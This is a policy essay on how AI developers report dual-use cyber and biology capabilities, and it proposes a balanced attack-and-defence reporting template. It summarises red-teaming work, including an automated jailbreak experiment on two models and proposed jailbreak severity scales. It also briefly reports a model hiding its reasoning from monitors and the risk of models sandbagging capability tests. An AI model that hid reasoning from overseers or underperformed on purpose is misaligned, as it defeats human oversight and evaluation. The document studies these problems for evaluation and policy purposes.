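Developers' safety frameworks are probably the main reason dual-use results are framed as offensive risks. In these policies, a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's CB-1 and the higher CB-2 both describe help with weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical levels also describe dangers, and the contents list of the GPT-6.2 card groups tests by the level they inform. Google DeepMind's framework has "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A company that has promised to act at such a level needs a test for it before launch, but it has made no similar promise that depends on defensive benefits, such as how many hospitals the model could protect.

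The thresholds are less exact than they look. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't say what biology score would trigger the next level, even as its models' scores keep rising. He still agrees with its decision on Mythos 5.2.

Attack is also easier to score than defense. As Chismon noted, a break-in either works or doesn't, whereas the value of a repair depends on other people. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws. Maintainers confirm 80 and patch 60, and 70% of users install the patches within a month. The reports then remove about as much exposure as fixing 42 flaws for every user. If attackers would have used only one in six of those flaws, the benefit falls to about seven. A tester would have to wait months for most of these numbers, and some are never recorded.

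An attack score, like a defence score, does not measure real-world effects. An intruder with a working exploit still has to choose a victim, get past other defences and find something worth stealing. Testers usually stop once the exploit works. They have good reasons, since they can't attack real companies and developers want a warning before any harm occurs. As a result, people often accept potential harm as evidence that AI helps attackers, while expecting actual results as evidence that it helps defenders.

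### Existing measures of defence

The simplest defensive measure is a count of flaws that outside organisations have confirmed or fixed. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved security customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 new Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

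The company's attack figures were larger and came with a comparison. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, more than five times the 166 that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed with the same surrounding software. Bot Mutiny gives no such baseline for the 81 Firefox flaws, so readers can't tell whether the model finds more flaws for Mozilla than a cheaper tool would.

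Mozilla's judgement is still some evidence, because Mozilla has to make the repairs and gains nothing from false alarms. Project Glasswing counted discoveries, but a count of fixes would be more useful because patching was the project's bottleneck. Google DeepMind counted fixes for CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs software. DeepMind's researchers had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025.

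The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that testers can score defence automatically. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs, and teams built systems to find and patch them without human help. A patch counted only if it removed the flaw and the program still worked. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

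Developers could add a test like this to a system card without waiting for anyone to install a patch, but it would not measure adoption. Planted flaws may also be easier to repair than natural ones. The contestants' systems combined language models with conventional bug-finding tools, so their scores do not show how much the models contributed.

### Crediting the model with other software's work

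That last problem affects attack tests too. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small language model that runs on a laptop. They gave it a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws. The model worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. This harness included searches for suspicious code patterns and a set of hand-made inputs likely to crash the program.

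| Configuration | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Model with the full harness | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-made parts, counting lines of code it correctly identified | 2 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-made parts, counting crashes it caused | 0 of 9 |

Conventional tools did nearly all of the work. Another component had already found the only flaw that the full system credited to the model's own reading of the code. However, anyone who saw only the top row might conclude that a tiny model could find every flaw in a program.

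The perfect score means little by itself, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the same nine flaws to improve the harness over five versions. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. The gap between the configurations is better evidence, but it comes from one model and one small program. A leading model would find more of the flaws without help, and the experiment did not vary model size.

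Harnesses matter for larger models as well. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. A system card can therefore credit the model with too much if the developer's harness is excellent, or miss what a skilled outsider could get the model to do if the harness is poor. For that reason, Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's result should count as a minimum and that the developer should publish the test conditions.

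In their other experiment, in January 2026, they sent 225 automated jailbreak attacks to each of two models that newer ones have since replaced. The attacks asked for help with explosives, phishing and hacking, and another AI model judged whether each one had worked.

| Model | Attacks that the AI judge counted as successful | Attacks that produced usable harmful content, according to a human reader |
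|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |

The judge often counted Claude's refusals as successes because they were well organised and engaged with the question. A buyer who rules out models that fail more than 30% of the time would have rejected both models without noticing that only one had given dangerous help.

The finding of zero harmful responses from Claude is uncertain because one researcher read each response once and did not record the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, though all three still rated GPT-4o much worse. The exact rates may not apply to current models, but the experiment is a good reason to ask what a tester means by a "successful" jailbreak.

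### Who hears about a capability first

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because of concerns that the full model could be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The lack of evidence doesn't settle that argument, since the delay might have prevented some misuse, but GPT-2 now looks harmless compared with models that anyone can download.

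In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 to everyone in stages, starting with the smallest and weakest version. Developers now more often stage access by user, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which gives defenders the strongest version first.

In coordinated disclosure, an older practice in software security, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar for AI. Developers and independent researchers would report a worrying capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond, before the public heard about them.

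In one imagined case, a developer discovers before launch that a model is good at hacking. The government and AI companies then use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The original report would have an offensive framing, but the response would be defensive.

The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because a maintainer can fix a flaw once for everyone, whereas thousands of organisations may have to respond to a new capability. Other developers may develop the same capability in the meantime, so waiting for every organisation to be ready could take far longer than the capability stays secret.

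The proposal also depended on what counts as a dual-use capability. O'Brien and colleagues started from the definition in the 2023 executive order, which covered only tasks that pose a serious risk. A coordinator using that definition would hear about many threats but few useful tools. The researchers wanted future definitions to include defensive uses, and asked developers to help identify capabilities that could protect people. They also warned that a vague definition might lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they were unsure of legal protection.

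Advance notice has since become more common, and the June executive order made it part of a voluntary framework. OpenAI also warned the public about Astra before launch. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It noted that such models could strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. OpenAI later said that a group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by wider access for defenders.

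By the launch on 3 September, the wording had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets our Critical threshold". The early notice gave defenders some time to prepare but included little detail about which systems were at risk. More detail would have helped them decide what to protect, but it might also have helped attackers find targets.

### What the law asks for

None of the three main sets of rules appears to require developers to report how much a model helps defenders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, also requires a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose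 AI must assess four specified risks, including "cyber offence", but the code has no matching category for cyber defence.

California's law sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a textbook or another source that isn't an AI foundation model. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with eight other models would not have met this test, however relevant it was to uplift, because another chatbot doesn't count as such a source.

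The law also lets developers redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify what they remove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of redactions. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a full account of an attack test could serve as instructions. But a developer can redact details that make a result look minor as easily as details that make it dangerous, and outsiders would not know which kind it had removed.

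Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information about the most powerful general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their availability. They also point out that the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require resistance to manipulation but don't define how to measure it. If regulators measured it by the share of attacks that an AI judge counts as successful, they could penalise a model because the judge had miscounted its polite refusals as successful attacks.

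These laws give companies a reason to spend their testing budgets on measuring harm, although they don't stop anyone from publishing defensive results. Evidence of benefits then tends to appear in launch posts, where readers expect less detail about methods.

### Incentives in both directions

An alarming result can benefit a developer by showing technical strength, justifying a limited release and supporting calls for rules that competitors would also have to follow. It can also hurt the developer if it helps bring about restrictions like those on Fable.

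A defensive description helps to sell security products. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and stresses that it stays within the limits researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also rated the model Critical. The rating is a warning to officials, but a security team looking for the most capable product could read it as a recommendation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses safeguards in a similar way, presenting them as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone.

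Public evaluators have an incentive to find dangers, because governments are more likely to fund an institute that finds them. They also depend on developers for early access, which could make them reluctant to embarrass a developer. The AI Security Institute described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in similar terms, which suggests that neither pressure much affected its wording that spring, though two posts are limited evidence.

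Security vendors sell more protection when customers fear attacks. But many now use leading AI models in their products, so they lose money when a government restricts one. Executives who would call AI hacking an emergency in a sales meeting therefore had a reason to call Fable "not uniquely good" in June. Both claims may be true, since a capability can be dangerous and widely available.

Two headlines about Astra's launch framed it in opposite ways, although a threat usually makes a stronger headline than a fix. In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote that the company had released the model "anyway". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* emphasised the safeguards, and the outlet explained that OpenAI had limited the model to defensive tasks such as secure code review. Just below the headline,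 however, it also reported that Astra could hide its reasoning from the company's monitors.

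## What a balanced reporting standard would contain

A developer could give all editors the same page of facts about a launch like Astra's, though they will probably still write opposite headlines. Several organisations have proposed parts of such a page since 2025. Most of their proposals focus on describing danger, so a balanced standard would need to add matching questions about defence. It could also borrow ways of presenting numbers that researchers in medicine, climate science and intelligence have tested on readers.

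### Six things to report

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares a would-be attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The attacker's money, skills and equipment are rungs already in place, and AI may add more. CSIS recommends that testers report:

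1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold for reaching it;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. which obstacle the model takes away or lowers;
4. how this affects the attacker's speed, reach, reliability and secrecy, and the skill needed;
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical limits still apply;
6. whether defenders could benefit from the same ability.

One of CSIS's examples shows why the second and fifth items matter. In 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of these and got 16 working viruses. The headline "AI designs working viruses" would be accurate, but it would omit that the researchers were experts with specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory for extensive screening. The result provides little evidence of what a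 novice could do and more evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do, since such a laboratory already has most of the capabilities needed.

CSIS compares its approach with the updated voluntary guidelines on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Both address marginal risk, meaning uplift for harmful purposes. NIST has also worked on a more general standard for testing AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, commented on an outline of it in September 2025.

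The CSIS list is a good start, but its first five items require details about harm, while the sixth can be answered with "yes". A developer could follow the list and still write four pages on attackers and one sentence on defenders. A balanced standard would include the same five questions about defenders: which protective outcome, for whom, what had limited them, how much changes, and what obstacles remain.

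### Severity scales for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 led to two proposals for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted one with its Project Glasswing partners, and the Center for a New American Security published the other in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while the model was still offline.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
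| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much skill and effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate measure |
| How easily can people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work when the model acts alone on a long task? | No separate measure | Depth |

In Anthropic's version, testers score each of the four criteria and add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Testers can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy it is to find or use.

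Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour from the model would score 0.

This is sensible for a single jailbreak, but a moving baseline can hide a gradual change. Suppose each of five successive models lets attackers do 10% more than the one before. Each increase looks small, but the fifth model lets attackers do 61% more than they could at the start. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the choice of baseline an open question. One answer is to report comparisons with both today's tools and those available on a fixed date.

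The zero rule also favours Anthropic in the dispute that prompted it. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration, so it would presumably score 0. But the demonstration was one easy task, and officials worried about what else the same technique might make possible. CNAS's process would address that concern better, because CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak, try variants and run it against other companies' models before rating it.

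Neither proposal accounts for how blocking the behaviour would hinder defenders. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both sides of safeguards, combining how reliably a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. A combined score can hide which of the two went wrong, so a report for officials should give the two results separately.

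Security specialists have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the AI field is now learning in months what the security industry took two decades to learn. One lesson is that people apply scoring rules inconsistently. When Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate flaws they had rated before, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Jailbreaks are less familiar than software flaws, so their ratings may vary even more.

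In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble Anthropic's, so the large developers may be converging on one scale.

### A checklist for biology and chemistry

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), covers chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, how testers built and scored it, how they got the best performance from the model, how well the model did, how well people or other tools did without it, and how the developer interpreted the result. The standard also includes examples of good reporting.

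Developers can use STREAM as a checklist when writing model reports, and outsiders can use it to grade the published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three model reports from spring 2025. It notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

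Checklists seem to improve reporting modestly. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. A 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues found that trial reports in those journals were more complete than reports elsewhere on 25 measures, but the difference was clear on only five. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal can refuse to print an incomplete one.

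STREAM addresses how well a developer documents its tests for dangerous capabilities. A report could meet all 28 criteria and still give officials no information about vaccines or outbreak surveillance if the developer ran no tests of either.

### Presenting the numbers

People can misread the figures in even a complete report. Psychologists have tested several ways to reduce such errors, mostly on patients, doctors and students rather than officials.

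Natural frequencies are counts of cases, such as "10 out of every 1,000", that show the size of each group. In the earlier invented example, Fable's new filter stopped 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 of them malicious, the filter would flag 99 malicious requests and 19,998 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in 200 would be malicious, though a reader given just the percentages could easily conclude that most are.

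A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that natural frequencies raised the share of people who solved problems of this kind from about 4% to 24%. Because about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong, a report should print the "one in 200" figure instead of expecting officials to work it out.

The standard would require reports to give absolute and relative changes together. In 1995 British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. In a 2011 review of 35 studies, Elie Akl and colleagues found that people understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well,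 but thought the relative ones were larger and found them more persuasive.

Odds ratios make the problem worse. CSIS mentions a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would be about 4.5%, and if half had succeeded, it would be about 82%. An official who reads only "4.7 times the odds" can't tell which of these is closer to the result.

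Stating both the gain and the loss, such as "found 40, missed 60", is an obvious response to equivalence framing, but the evidence for it is limited. Katrina Armstrong and colleagues showed 451 people awaiting jury duty in Philadelphia graphs of how many patients survived, how many died, or both. People who saw both graphs understood the figures better than people who saw only deaths. In two of three scenarios they were also more willing to have preventive surgery, about as willing as people who saw only survival, so showing both didn't put their choices halfway between those of the other two groups.

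Probability words are another source of confusion. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, meant odds of about 65%, but found that colleagues who had agreed to the phrase meant anything from 20% to 80%. The phrase "cannot rule out", which developers use, is vaguer still, since it would be true at 2% or at 60%.

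The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies now give such words fixed meanings, but not the same ones.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while climate scientists call it "likely". Many readers don't follow either scale. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who tended to read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the terms helped, but many answers still fell outside the official ranges. A report on AI should therefore put a number next to every probability term,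 in the sentence itself and not in a key at the back.

Developers might worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible. In experiments with nearly 6,000 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

### A one-page template

Medicine has a precedent for putting all this on a single page. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a "drug facts box", a table that gives numbers for a drug's benefits and side effects alongside those for people who didn't take it. In one of two randomised trials published in 2009, 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who read the summaries that normally came with the advertisements.

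A similar page for AI could extend the invented test in which the model found 40 of 100 planted flaws and wrote working attacks for 10. Suppose testers also asked the model to repair the flaws, and ran the best existing tool on the same software with the same time and budget. All the figures below are invented.

| Question | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success? | Code that uses the flaw to take over the program | A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working |
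| How often did the model succeed? | 10 of 100 flaws (90 failures) | 28 of 100 flaws (72 failures) |
| What range is plausible, allowing for chance? | 6 to 17 | 20 to 37 |
| How did today's best public tool do? | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| How did the best tool of January 2025 do? | 1 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| What did the model add to today's tool? | 8 more per 100, or 5 times as many | 19 more per 100, or about 3 times as many |
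| Which bottleneck does it reduce? | Two days of a specialist's work on each attack | One day of a maintainer's work on each patch |
| What remains to be done? | Choose a victim and get past other defences | Review the patch and get users to install it |
| How long does it take? | 3 hours to write an attack | 2 hours to write a patch, 6 days to review it, and 30 more until half of users have it |
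| Who can use the model now? | Nobody with permission, though someone could steal an account | 40 vetted organisations, but hardly any small ones |

The rest of the page covers matters that apply to both columns.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How well did it search? | It found 40 flaws and raised 25 false alarms. The existing tool found 22 flaws, 18 of which the model also found. |
| What were the conditions? | Safeguards were off. The testers used their best harness and spent up to six hours on each flaw. A better harness might do more, so these results are a minimum. |
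| How well do the safeguards work? | They block 46 of 50 requests for attacks, and wrongly block 12 of 100 requests for ordinary repairs. |
| What does the developer conclude? | If anyone could use the model today, attackers would be likely (about 70%) to gain more over the first three months. With access limited to the 40 organisations, defenders would be very likely (about 90%) to gain more. |
| What would change this? | A public tool that writes at least 8 of the 10 attacks, patches that reach half of users within three days, or evidence of stolen access |
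| What is the developer withholding, and why? | The attack code and the harness's instructions, because criminals could reuse them. An outside evaluator has seen both, and the developer will reconsider publication in six months. |
| Who has an interest in the result? | The developer sells the model to security teams and paid the outside evaluator. |

A writer could still take an alarming headline from this page ("AI writes five times as many attacks") or a reassuring one ("AI repairs nearly three times as many flaws as it attacks"), but a journalist or an official could quickly find the other figure in the next column.

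Subtracting one column from the other would be misleading, because one working attack can hit thousands of victims and one patch can protect thousands of users. The 28 patches therefore do not necessarily outweigh the 10 attacks. The ranges account only for chance in which flaws the testers planted, and don't show whether those flaws resemble real ones.

The row stating what would change the conclusion may be the most useful to a government. If the developer publishes it at launch, officials can tell three months later whether a restriction still makes sense, without debating it again from the start.

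### Objections

Balance can mislead when the harm is far greater than the benefit. Derek Koehler found in experiments published in 2016 that people who read a comment from an expert on each side of a question became worse at telling where experts largely agreed, even though they saw how many experts took each side. A defensive paragraph in every report could similarly make it harder for readers to tell when the harm far outweighs the benefit.

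The template avoids some of this because "no protective use found" is an acceptable answer. For a model whose only unusual skill was writing ransomware, the attack column would be full and most of the defence column would say "none". Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in its rules for Fable 5, blocking requests for ransomware and data-destroying tools, which it says offer attackers far more than defenders, while allowing the repair of known flaws. Balance here means asking the same questions about both uses and publishing the answers, even if one use gets more space or the conclusion favours one side.

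Companies could also use the defence column as advertising. American rules on prescription drug advertisements have long required a "fair balance" between benefits and side effects, yet most readers given the summaries that came with those advertisements chose the weaker heartburn drug. A duty to mention both sides is evidently not enough. The template tries to prevent such advertising by requiring both columns to use the same flaws, the same existing tool and a definition of success that somebody else can check. A company could not claim that a model "empowers defenders" without reporting the number of patches.

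This strictness might lead a developer to leave out some real benefits that are difficult to count, such as a small hospital's security team working faster. The page could list such a benefit as "not measured", so that officials would at least know nobody had checked.

A more serious worry is that detail can help attackers. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for auditors to check, but not instructions that would enable misuse. A criminal would learn little from the counts in the template beyond the fact that such attacks are possible, but much more from the names of affected programs, so those names should stay secret until maintainers have published repairs. In biology, even naming a pathogen or the step at which a model helps most could reveal too much, so the public page might have to give ranges or leave rows blank. The developer should then say that it has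 withheld something, and an evaluator with clearance should confirm that the omission doesn't change the conclusion.

Finally, developers can game any score. They could make their model look impressive by comparing it with a weak tool, or make a jailbreak look trivial by comparing the model with a strong one. Automated graders are also easy to fool. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges still counted most responses as successful jailbreaks after researchers had removed all the factual content and left only a malicious tone. A model may also perform badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities.

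Several precautions would make gaming harder. Developers could register the task, the comparison tools and the definition of success before running the test. Someone outside the company could choose the comparison tools, and testers could report every attempt instead of the best one. Testers would need other methods to deal with a model that hides its abilities. But a whole page of related figures would be harder to manipulate than a single severity score, since an exaggeration in one row would often look odd beside the others.

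### Who could adopt and check it

Developers could adopt the template now, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, which already brings the large companies together on severity ratings. They know the most about their models, and a common format would keep a company from looking more dangerous than its rivals just because it disclosed more. However, an industry body would be judging its own members' products. Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many developers, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies currently listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

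Independent checking is the weakest part of current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious body to set the format and repeat a sample of the tests. CSIS wants it to coordinate with other agencies, national laboratories and outside experts on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. The UK's AI Security Institute could start by using the template for its own posts, which wouldn't require any company's consent.

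Private auditors could do some of the work, but they have interests too. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked what the field most needs. They placed protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh for importance, and specifications for rigorous adversarial testing second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing. *AI Security Priorities* discloses this at length, names the recommendations that could bring the company business, and states that the independent reviewers received the full disclosure before they began. This disclosure is a better model for the last row of the template than the usual line about competing interests.

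Government buyers may have the most practical leverage. CSIS recommends that agencies require repeated evaluations of the advanced models they buy, and an agency could add a completed page to the contract. Riegler and colleagues also want buyers to ask for measures of real harm, how much the model and the surrounding software each contributed, and evaluation code that auditors can inspect.

They also identify a gap the template can't close by itself. A company that builds a powerful harness around somebody else's model may create a capability the model's developer never saw. European guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and building a harness requires no training. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the complete system should have to assess it. Under that rule,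 the harness builder would fill in a new page, and the developer's page would remain a minimum.

### Testing whether it helps officials

A format that looks fair to its designers may not improve anyone's decisions, so a government should test it before making it compulsory. The drug facts box trials are a useful model for this. Officials would read about several invented test results, some with strong evidence of uplift and some with hardly any. For each result, they would get either an ordinary press summary or the template, with either attack or defence first. Changing the order in the template would mean swapping the columns and the opening sentence.

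Each official would then say how strictly the government should limit access, from 0 to 100. Let R be the average answer. Two differences matter:

framing gap = R(attack first) − R(defence first), for the same result

sensitivity = R(strong uplift) − R(weak uplift), for the same order

A good template should shrink the framing gap and increase sensitivity. The invented answers below show what success might look like.

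| Result and order | Ordinary summary | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Strong uplift, attack first | 70 | 66 |
| Strong uplift, defence first | 50 | 62 |
| Weak uplift, attack first | 62 | 34 |
| Weak uplift, defence first | 42 | 30 |
| Framing gap | 20 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 8 | 32 |

Measuring only the framing gap would be a mistake. If the template were so dense that every official gave up and answered 50, the gap would fall to zero, but so would sensitivity, and the government would treat a trivial result like a dangerous one.

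Since people disagree about how strict a government should be, the researchers would also need questions with right answers. They could ask how many attacks the existing tool managed, or who can use the model now. They could also ask officials to make forecasts from real reports, such as the chance that a public model will match a result within six months. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, an official who said 80% would score 0.64, and one who said 30% would score 0.09.

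The officials should include people who already have firm views, because the Danish politicians who received more evidence relied more on their existing attitudes. A template that helped only undecided officials might still be worth using, but its designers would know not to expect it to produce agreement. The researchers should also time the readers, because a minister's adviser may spend two minutes on a launch. A page that works only after 15 minutes of study would need a shorter version, which would also need testing.
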